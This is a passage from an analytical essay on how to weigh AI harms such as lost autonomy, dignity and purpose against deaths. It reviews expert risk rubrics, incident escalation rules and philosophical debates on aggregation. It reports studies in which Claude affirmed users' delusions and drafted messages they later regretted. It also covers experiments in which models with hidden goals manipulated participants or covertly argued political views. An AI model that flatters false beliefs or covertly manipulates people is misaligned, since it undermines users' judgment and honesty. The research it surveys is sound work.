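| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" |

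Authoritarian lock-in means a regime so entrenched that nobody can realistically remove it.

The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments continue as usual. The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
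| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Pragmatic measures lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Two of these, "power centralization" and "inequality and unemployment", could cause enormous harm without killing many people.

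The probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. Part of that gap may therefore exist because the studies defined a catastrophe differently.

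### Is authoritarian lock-in as bad as a million deaths?

The rubric rates more than a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and the global collapse of democracy as equally severe. Saeri and colleagues warn that these harms may not be equally severe. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of more than 1 million, and say that a separate expert study would be needed to decide this.

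The Swedish survey weight for political and civil rights offers a rough check. On that scale, a million deaths that each take away 40 years of life are as bad as 465 million people losing all those rights for one year. If a global collapse took away the same rights from four billion people for twenty years, the loss would equal about 170 million such deaths. The scale's link to death is shaky, and nobody designed it for outcomes like this. But the collapse would still be as bad as a million such deaths if the weight were about 170 times smaller.

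The money anchor seems to err the other way, since its implied price of $100,000 per death is far below the official American value.

Mismatched anchors can distort the ranking of risks. Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of killing two million people, another has a 10% chance of causing a global lock-in, and a third has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion loss but no deaths. All three get the same score at the top level. If a lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, the second risk is fifty times worse than the first and deserves far more attention. Risks to democracy may therefore rank too low, and mainly financial risks too high.

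Experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures, but the results don't show which kind of harm they had in mind. They may have been thinking mainly of money, which is easy to picture and quantify, so the figure is weak evidence about a loss of purpose. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the anchors could also move a risk above or below 10%. After a pilot, they had raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some existing harms exceeded the lower figure. With the new threshold, a $50 billion loss fell between two levels.

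Averaging the levels is also a problem because it treats every step as the same size. Severe physical harm runs from about a hundred casualties to a million deaths, so two severe outcomes can differ by a factor of 10,000. One expert might give a risk a 90% chance of substantial harm and a 10% chance of catastrophe, while another gives it an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of severe harm. Both averages are 3.2. If all the harm were deaths and the severe outcome meant a thousand of them, the first expert would expect at least 100,000 deaths and the second fewer than 300. The top five risks in the study are only 0.05 points apart, so their order means very little.

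The rubric also lacks a category for psychological harm, dependence or loss of purpose. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when the experts could choose any three risks as their greatest concerns. The rankings may differ because the rubric missed some of what concerned them, or because the second question went to everyone, including people with no expertise in overreliance.

The rubric also had no category for possible harm to AI systems themselves, so the experts had to adapt the one for human rights. Many found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading the resulting low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant. The same caution seems reasonable for any loss that the categories don't describe.

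### Two incidents stuck at level 3

Severity levels can also determine whether anyone responds after an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases.

The rules work as a flowchart with eight criteria. Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls outside the rules' scope. Some events, such as help with a biological weapon or a developer losing control of a model, trigger escalation before anyone is hurt. For the rest, assessors check whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones and, if so, can treat them all as one case. They then rate the severity of the harm, which normally has to reach level 4 on a five-level scale. The remaining criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible damage and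 near misses.

Five of the ten cases led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no international response. The rules worked well for sudden, serious events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for two cases in which the main harms were emotional or concerned people's dignity. One was the wave of sexualised images that Grok produced, and the other was psychological harm among chatbot users, including distress and emotional dependence.

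When Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's quantified definitions, neither case reached level 4 in any category, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores, so harm in several categories counted no more than harm in one.

Both cases still led to escalation because the assessors grouped many small harms together and judged the overall pattern more serious. That judgment went beyond the quantified definitions, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge differently. A regulator who applied the definitions strictly could have left both cases at level 3. Grouping also works poorly for a harm that continues indefinitely, so Gomez and colleagues propose watching for changes in its rate.

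Adding the levels would not fix the scale, because levels are ranks and two harms at level 3 don't make a harm at level 6. To combine harms, assessors need to know how large each one is within its level. On the scale from the Delphi study, three financial losses of $10 million total $30 million, which is still level 3, while three losses of $50 million total $150 million, which is level 4. Assessors can't total violations of dignity at level 3 this way, because they have no amounts to add.

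The Swiss method can add such harms because every class has a value in francs. A typical class 3 harm is worth about 275 million francs, so three would total 825 million and fall in class 4. Under a similar rule, the Grok images would probably have ranked above level 3. But someone would first have to decide what value to give a violation of dignity at each level, and whether harms in different categories are separate. Otherwise, the same woman's distress might count once as psychological harm and again as a violation of her rights.

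### Adding, matching and pricing

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose an AI-run disinformation campaign leads to riots in which 50 people die. Another 20,000 suffer shock, 200,000 live through a ten-day breakdown of public order, and the country has a class 5 loss of confidence in its government.

The British rail weights would give 50 for the deaths and 20 for the shock, so deaths would make up 71% of the total. They don't count the lost confidence. The Swiss method values the deaths at 370 million francs, the disorder at 1 billion and the lost confidence at about 2.7 billion. Even without the shock, this total equals the value of about 550 deaths, and the deaths that occurred make up only 9% of it. Dutch analysts would report a fairly low level for deaths and a possibly much higher one for democracy, but wouldn't combine them into a total.

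A weighted sum like the railway's assumes that each kind of harm is worth a fixed fraction of a death, so the thousandth case of shock adds as much as the first. It also requires counting harms person by person, which works for trauma after a crash and might work for illness caused by a chatbot. It is less suited to damage to an institution, which is more than the sum of the harms to individuals.

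Matched levels require less precision because the people who write the definitions only have to find outcomes that seem about equally bad. Readers can also see which kind of harm put a threat in the top level. But the method ignores differences within a level and can't combine harms without further weights. Mistakes are also easy to miss, because readers may not notice that a table listing lock-in beside a million deaths treats the two as about equally bad.

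Measuring severity in money is the most demanding approach, because every harm must have a price and a franc of one kind of damage must be as bad as a franc of another. Prices let a developer compare the total harm with the cost of a safeguard. They also make strange trade-offs easy to find, such as the one between disorder and lost life. But the Swiss prices for the most intangible harms come from assigning franc values to matched severity levels, so they are no more reliable than the matching.

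All three methods require judgments about values. Gomez and colleagues concede this about their own scale, and add that thresholds favour harms that are easy to quantify over harms that are diffuse or fall mainly on marginalised groups. For harms such as lost autonomy and dignity, matched levels are probably the best of the three for now, because they don't require a price or a count of cases that nobody has. But the anchors need much better evidence. A study could ask people how many deaths would be as bad as ten years without free elections in a country the size of France, and publish the spread of answers along with the average. It should include members of the public, because expertise in AI doesn't help anyone judge how bad it is to lose their freedom.

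## What has been measured of these losses in people who use AI?

Even with better anchors, a regulator who wanted to know how much autonomy or purpose people have lost because of AI would need the four quantities described earlier: the number of people affected, the depth of the loss, its duration and the share that AI caused. None of the main studies so far has measured all four. Researchers who analyse real conversations can see how common a worrying pattern is, but not whether AI caused it. Experiments can show that AI changed people's opinions, but mostly in short conversations with paid volunteers.

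### Autonomy in 1.5 million conversations

The most detailed evidence on autonomy comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed a week of conversations with Claude in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes. Doctors have similar potential to disempower their patients, because they control access to medicines and shape what patients understand about their own health, but whether harm results depends on how they use that position.

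One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a more capable one rated the rest on four levels, starting at "none". The next table gives shortened definitions of the other three.

| Potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | The AI validates a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
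| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user seeks advice on minor decisions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a fairly loose test, since moderate and severe are only one level apart.

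Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

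Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. It more often agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected, such as being watched by relatives and intelligence agencies. Most of these users wanted agreement and built on it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't realize it was false. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their own values, since the signs of this often included regret. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would miss many of these losses and might train its models to cause more of them.

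The rise in disempowerment potential between late 2024 and late 2025 was measured in the same sample of rated conversations. It also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it.

### From potential to realised harm

Some transcripts contained signs that harm had occurred. Some users had ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of realised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of realised action distortion in 0.018%. They found no realised distortion of value judgments, but someone who had absorbed an AI's values might never notice. They think the true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

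Even these figures fall far short of measuring lost autonomy. They count conversations, not people. The levels describe what happened in a conversation, not its effect on the user, which may have been slight. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not tell how long any effect lasted.

There was also no comparison group, so the figures provide no baseline for estimating AI's share.

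### How far can AI move opinions?

Experiments can better isolate AI's contribution because researchers can randomly assign who talks to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

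In the first two experiments, AI moved people's views by 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The figure for elite debaters, including four world champions, was 8.3 points. AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it could provide, since its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had practised against it.

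Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Assuming that the original change lasted all year would therefore greatly overstate the total.

People outside an experiment may never have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion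 by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it is fairly reassuring. But the covert chatbot could not raise its topic, and many people may rarely discuss economic policy with an assistant. A chatbot that raised the subject, or one that people regularly consulted about politics, might have a larger effect. Even a small effect could matter in a close election, because one percent of 100 million users is a million people.

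In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power found in experiments has not appeared in the real world. This absence is only weak evidence of safety, since a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice.

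### Why a changed belief is not yet a loss of autonomy

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives a person facts and reasons to examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by inventing a deadline. If a woman opposes a new tax, learns from a chatbot that it would pay for her local hospital, checks the claim and changes her mind, she has been rationally persuaded and has not lost her judgment. The paper treats manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails, and a changed belief as an outcome that may be good or bad for the person.

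The Google DeepMind researchers measured both in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with a model that had a hidden goal. The researchers gave the model the same kind of goal in two versions, telling it to use manipulative tactics in one and not to deceive anyone in the other. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

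In the policy conversations, a manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. How much an opinion changes is therefore a poor measure of how much manipulation took place.

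The results also varied by country and subject, and the effects were weakest for health. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. Participants were largely unable to tell the true claims from the false ones, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People who change their minds in these conditions are still weighing reasons, but they have little chance to find out whether those reasons are good.

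One way to detect a loss of autonomy would be to see what happens when people learn the truth. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people trusted it more when it argued for the conspiracy. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

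These participants had been misled, but they could still revise their beliefs when they got better evidence, which is a large part of autonomy. Someone who kept the false belief after learning that the AI had lied, with no other reason to hold it, would have suffered a deeper loss. The share of people who do this would measure the depth of the loss better than the number of points an opinion moves.

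### Signs of mental illness among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society, in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, applied the first two percentages to 800 million weekly users, which gives 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added.

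These estimates count people, unlike the Claude figures, but they do not show that AI made any of them ill. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so a product with this many users will have many in distress. In a 2022 US government survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Some people may also turn to ChatGPT because they are already ill, and some may get useful help from it.

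The estimates also include false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. For example, if 0.05% of users really had signs of psychosis or mania and the detection system found four-fifths of them, it would correctly flag 0.04% of all users. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03%, the total would be 0.07%, and more than two-fifths of the flags would be wrong.

Uncertainty about how much of the harm AI caused affects the result even more. Suppose all 560,000 people had a four-week episode as bad as acute schizophrenia, which has a disability weight of 0.778. Together they would lose about 33,500 healthy years. If AI caused 1% of this loss, its share would be about 335 years, equivalent to about eight deaths with 40 years of life lost per death. If AI caused half, its share would be equivalent to about 420 such deaths. OpenAI's data don't show which percentage is closer to the truth.

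Gomez and colleagues treat these estimates as evidence of a "standing condition", an ongoing harm with no clear beginning or end. The category is useful, but using it means assuming that AI causes at least some of the harm.

Randomised trials could test that assumption, although few have lasted long. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and MIT assigned nearly 1,000 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The people who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

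### Lost jobs and lost purpose

The data on loss of purpose are weaker still, because most are counts of jobs. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. If each person was unemployed for a year, the British estimate of a 0.46-point drop in life satisfaction would imply a loss of about 96,000 WELLBYs.

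This count could be far too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, perhaps to impress investors, or may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Many of the people laid off will have found work within a few months. But the count leaves out graduates whom companies never hired and freelance translators whose clients stopped giving them work, since neither group was laid off.

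Few studies have looked directly at how AI affects people's experience of work. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) used a long-running German survey to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health, but their data ended in 2020, before ChatGPT. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran online experiments with about 3,500 people doing office tasks such as writing emails. People who had used AI for one task were more bored and less motivated when they did the next task alone.

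Neither result is much evidence about people's sense of purpose. Someone can be bored for ten minutes without doubting that their career matters, and a satisfied worker may still feel that AI does the important part of the job. Researchers would learn more by asking people, before their employer introduces AI and for several years afterwards, whether their work is worthwhile. They would need to keep surveying people who leave their jobs, because those people may have lost the most.

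### Losing influence as a society

People could also lose control over their society while keeping their own judgment intact. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could lead to this without any system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these roles, organisations that use it will tend to outcompete those that don't. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but together they leave institutions needing people less and with less reason to serve them. Losses in one area can then make others worse, since workers who can no longer threaten to strike have less influence over the government that might protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, and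 class it as an existential catastrophe.

Studies of individual users could miss this kind of loss completely. Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude it from their definition but see a possible connection. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams routinely defer to the AI, a growing amount of important work could reflect values they don't hold.

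*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because chip factories and data centres depend on stable economies and governments, and a society whose institutions were failing might be unable to keep improving AI. This objection is strongest against scenarios that end in collapse, and weaker against those where institutions continue to function well but stop serving people.

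People might also use AI to defend themselves, for example by having it read every proposed law and warn them about any that would hurt them. But a warning only helps if the government still has to care what voters think. Oil-rich states, whose governments can raise money without taxing citizens much, are an imperfect comparison. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive even when a government depends less on its people's work.

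Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's spread through the economy, including its share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions it makes. These indicators would measure how much AI does, not how much influence people have lost. A company could let AI make most of its decisions while its owners and staff still set the goals and overturn anything they dislike. Regulators would also need to know how often people successfully challenge an AI's decisions, and whether government policy still changes when public opinion does.

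Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which monitor fraud continuously and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. Before regulators could do this for AI, companies would have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's "emotional attachment" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but are not the same, so nobody can combine the two companies' figures or say which product does more harm. Record-keeping would also have to start soon, because a baseline is much harder to reconstruct after most people have changed how they work and make decisions.

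## Can small losses to many people outweigh deaths?

Even with complete records, someone would have to decide how to add up millions of small losses. DALYs, QALYs and WELLBYs all multiply the size of a loss by the number of people who suffer it. A death that takes away 40 years of life therefore counts the same as 40,000 people each losing a thousandth of the value of one year, or about nine hours' worth.

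These sums grow quickly with the number of people who use AI, and so do the errors in them. In the earlier example, ten million users each lost one good day a year, and their combined loss would count as much as 685 deaths. With 100 million users, an error of 0.001 in a weight adds or removes the equivalent of 2,500 deaths, and the uncertainty interval for the weight of mild anxiety is 28 times as wide as that error. Even perfect measurement would not settle the moral question of whether small losses to different people add up to something as bad as a death.

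### From headaches to deaths

*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) argues that enough small losses can outweigh a death. Most people would probably accept that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and that enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. Norcross continues the chain until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If every step is right, some finite number of mild headaches is also worse than one death, which most people deny.

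Someone who rejects this conclusion could look for a misfortune so bad that one case is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Death is the obvious candidate, but if it qualified, one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone else in the universe, which is very hard to believe.

Norcross also argues that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. Not knowing who the victims will be doesn't make this trade acceptable, because a law that had two randomly chosen voters executed would be as bad as one that named them. A better reply is that most drivers share both the risk and the convenience. Someone who risks becoming dependent on a useful chatbot also benefits from it, but a woman whose photograph a stranger alters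 bears the harm without the benefit.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a second argument, based on small risks of death. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. Most people would also accept that risk to avoid a day-long headache, perhaps by driving to a pharmacy. It seems to follow that five million such headaches are worse than one death.

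Some philosophers reject the first step. According to Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), Michael Otsuka thinks we should not add up many people's complaints about a low risk of death when one person is certain to suffer serious harm. This protects the one person, but about five others die as a result.

### Jones in the transmitter room

The best-known argument against adding up small losses to many people comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

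Scanlon's reason is that we should be able to justify our actions to each person separately. Jones has a strong objection to an hour of shocks, while each viewer has only a weak objection to missing part of a match. The viewers can't combine their objections, because no single person suffers the combined loss.

This approach has trouble with large harms if it is applied strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice, based on Derek Parfit's work, between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest individual complaint, but sparing them instead of the million seems wrong. Scanlon allowed the number of people to count when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one.

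The philosopher Larry Temkin sees the conflict as a reason to doubt that "better than" is always transitive (that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C). One of his examples compares a series of very long lives. The first contains two years of excruciating torture. In each life after that, the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, until the last life contains a trivial discomfort lasting millions of years. Each life seems worse than the one before, yet most people would prefer the last to the first.

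Norcross replies that giving up transitivity could leave us with no acceptable choice. A tram driver might have to choose between causing one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches, with each option worse than one of the others. A regulator has a further reason to keep transitivity, because a severity scale can't have a top level if the harms rank in a circle.

### Adding only the larger claims

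*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes a compromise, often called limited aggregation. Everyone who stands to lose something has a claim to help. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim competing with it. The decision-maker adds up the claims that count and helps the group with the larger total.

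In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) treats a harm as close enough in severity to death to be weighed against it if a person may avoid that harm themselves instead of saving a stranger's life. A person may spend their own money to avoid becoming paraplegic, even if it could save a stranger's life, but may not spend it to avoid a headache. On this view, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

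By this test, the ten million users who each lost a day would have no claims that count against a death, so their losses would count as zero equivalent deaths instead of 685. Displaced translators might have claims that count, because many people would think it permissible to keep a life's work rather than give it up to save one stranger. But Voorhoeve's principle does not yet cover decisions involving risk, which a threshold has to deal with.

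The main objection, from Joe Horton, concerns groups that contain people with different claims. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains it with hospital wards. Suppose that four lost limbs are as bad as one death, that four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia, and that a lost finger is too minor to count against a death. The hospital has to make these choices:

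| Choice | First option | Second option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Save one life | Save five people's limbs | Second |
| Two | Prevent 100 cases of paraplegia | Save 1,000 people's fingers | Second |
| Both together | Save the life and prevent the paraplegia | Save the limbs and the fingers | First |

The last verdict is hard to avoid. A hospital that could save either one life or 1,000 fingers would save the life. It would be absurd for it to switch to the other group because 100 people facing paraplegia joined the dying man and only five people facing the loss of a limb joined the other group. But this means that two options can each be preferred separately and rejected when combined.

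Hart thinks limited aggregation is defensible despite this problem, because combinations often have a value that their parts lack. A football team with the better player in every position can still lose to a team that plays well together. This defence may be philosophically sound, but it leaves regulators with a practical problem, because their decision could depend on whether a company reports two dangers together or separately.

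Another difficulty is that small losses can add up over repeated decisions. If each of 1,000 AI products takes 0.001 of a year from the same people, every loss may be too small to count against a death, although each person loses a whole year. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) answers a related argument by Horton by rejecting its assumptions about how decisions at different times should fit together. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by adding up each person's losses from all AI products.

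### What the public accepts

In 1990, an early draft of Oregon's Medicaid ranking placed capping teeth above treating life-threatening appendicitis because caps cost less per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. Public outrage helped end the plan to rank treatments this way. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, suggests that many people objected to the idea that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh saving a life, and reviews relevant surveys.

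The next table combines two of those surveys with a later one of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. The last column shows the share of respondents who said no number of the smaller harms could outweigh the larger one. The shares for the first two surveys depend on assumptions about how individuals answered.

| Respondents | Larger harm | Smaller harm | "No number" |
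|---|---|---|---|
| 42 university students | Ten deaths | A cyst on the hand | 40% |
| 42 university students | Ten deaths | A benign brain tumour causing severe headaches | 5% |
| 827 Americans | Ten people paralysed in all four limbs | Paralysis of one foot | 24% |
| 827 Americans | Ten people paralysed in all four limbs | Paralysis of both legs | 4% |
| 532 people, mostly from philosophy | One death | A mild headache for a day | 95% |
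| 532 people, mostly from philosophy | One death | Paraplegia | 32% |

In every survey, people were much less willing to add up the milder harm. But the results don't show what share of the public would refuse to trade deaths for minor harms. Only the American researchers chose a sample to represent a whole population, and they did not ask about deaths. A paralysed foot is also too serious to represent a minor harm such as a headache.

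Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The American researchers found that people were much more likely to answer "no number" when asked whom to help than when asked which benefits were equal. The questions that anchor disability weights to death are about which programme has the greater overall health benefit, so some respondents may have accepted an exchange rate between illness and death that they would not want a government to act on.

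People may also refuse to add small harms because they can't picture large numbers. Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that we may not feel much difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. But this would explain the surveys only if the felt importance of extra people stopped growing at some point. Voorhoeve notes that our untrained sense of number seems to be roughly logarithmic, so it grows more slowly as numbers rise but never reaches a ceiling. Until someone tests this explanation properly, a regulator shouldn't dismiss the refusals as a mistake.

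### Losses as limits on action

These surveys concern whom to help when resources are limited. Rights theorists also ask what anyone may *do* to a person. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are "side constraints", which limit how we may pursue our goals and are not another quantity to maximize. He wrote that when we sacrifice one person for others, no larger being receives both the loss and the gain, because the loss falls on a separate person who has only one life.

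A rights theorist can therefore agree with Norcross that a world with one more death and far fewer headaches is better, yet deny that anyone may kill an innocent person to create it. Tomlin likewise argues that even if we ought to cure the many before saving the one, it doesn't follow that we may kill the one to cure the many.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) tries to explain such limits without simply asserting that people have rights. Suppose Grey's organ would add many more years to White's life than Grey would lose by donating it. If people could demand organs whenever they would benefit more than the owner, White couldn't count on keeping the organ either, because someone else might soon need it more. Everyone has reason to want secure control over their own body. A similar argument applies to covert manipulation. If a company were allowed to manipulate people whenever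 the total benefit was large enough, nobody could rely on their own judgment.

In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating also bases protection against harm on autonomy. Serious injuries interfere with almost anything a person might want to do, so avoiding them takes priority over providing benefits, even when the benefits add up to more wellbeing.

Limits work best for deliberate acts. A law could forbid a company to design a chatbot that secretly changes people's votes, however much users enjoyed the chatbot. Limits are harder to apply to accidental harm, because almost every product has some chance of seriously harming someone, and banning all such risks would ban nearly everything. Many rights theorists also allow violations that would prevent a large enough disaster, so someone has to decide how large it must be. A regulator with the resources to prevent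 only one of two accidental harms would still have to compare them.

### Losses that cannot be ranked

People who say that dignity has no price might mean that nobody may trade it away, or that no scale can rank it against other goods. The second claim is called incommensurability. Norcross uses a strict version, in which neither of two outcomes is better than the other, and the two are not even roughly equal.

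The claim that one death and a billion headaches can't be ranked offers less protection against killing than it seems to. Suppose the claim is true, and the only options are to kill one person or allow the headaches. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, both options are wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, both are allowed. Neither rule makes only the killing wrong, as a right to life would.

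There is some reason to think that some options are incommensurable. Ruth Chang, whose work *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* applies to the far future, argues that two options can be unequal without either being better. Suppose someone can't choose between preventing 10,000 deaths and preventing ten years without elections. If the two were exactly equal, preventing 10,001 deaths should be better than preventing the ten years without elections. If the person still can't choose, either the original options weren't equal or the person doesn't know their own values precisely enough to say.

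But this uncertainty has limits, since nearly everyone would rather postpone an election by a day than let a million people die. In the survey suggested earlier, respondents could give the lowest and highest numbers of deaths that they find hard to compare with ten years without free elections. Any number above that range would be clearly worse to them than losing elections, and any number below it clearly less bad.

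### The end of self-government

Summed metrics count each person's loss the same however many others share it. This can be wrong for political freedom. If a random 1% of citizens lost the vote, election results would rarely change and politicians would still fear losing office. If everyone lost it, nobody could remove a bad government. The last citizens to lose the vote therefore lose far more protection than the first, and their loss also leaves those who had already lost it worse off.

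If a country of 50 million people permanently lost its political and civil rights, the loss under the Swedish weight of 0.086 would be 4.3 million years of full capability each year, equivalent to about 107,500 deaths. The weight's link to death is uncertain, and because the weight comes from questions about individual lives, it may also leave out some of the damage that occurs only when a whole society loses its freedom.

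This makes a collective loss larger than the sum of losses measured one person at a time, but the harm still falls on individuals. Some people think self-government is also valuable apart from what it does for anyone. Scanlon's theory of what people owe each other leaves out such impersonal values. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) gives natural beauty and cultural goods as examples of what the theory excludes.

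Suppose an AI government gave people exactly the policies they would have voted for. Their lives might go just as well, but many people would still think they had lost something. They could say that each citizen has a claim to a share in decisions, or that a self-governing society is simply better in itself. Scanlon's theory could accept only the first explanation, because it considers only personal complaints, though these need not be about wellbeing.

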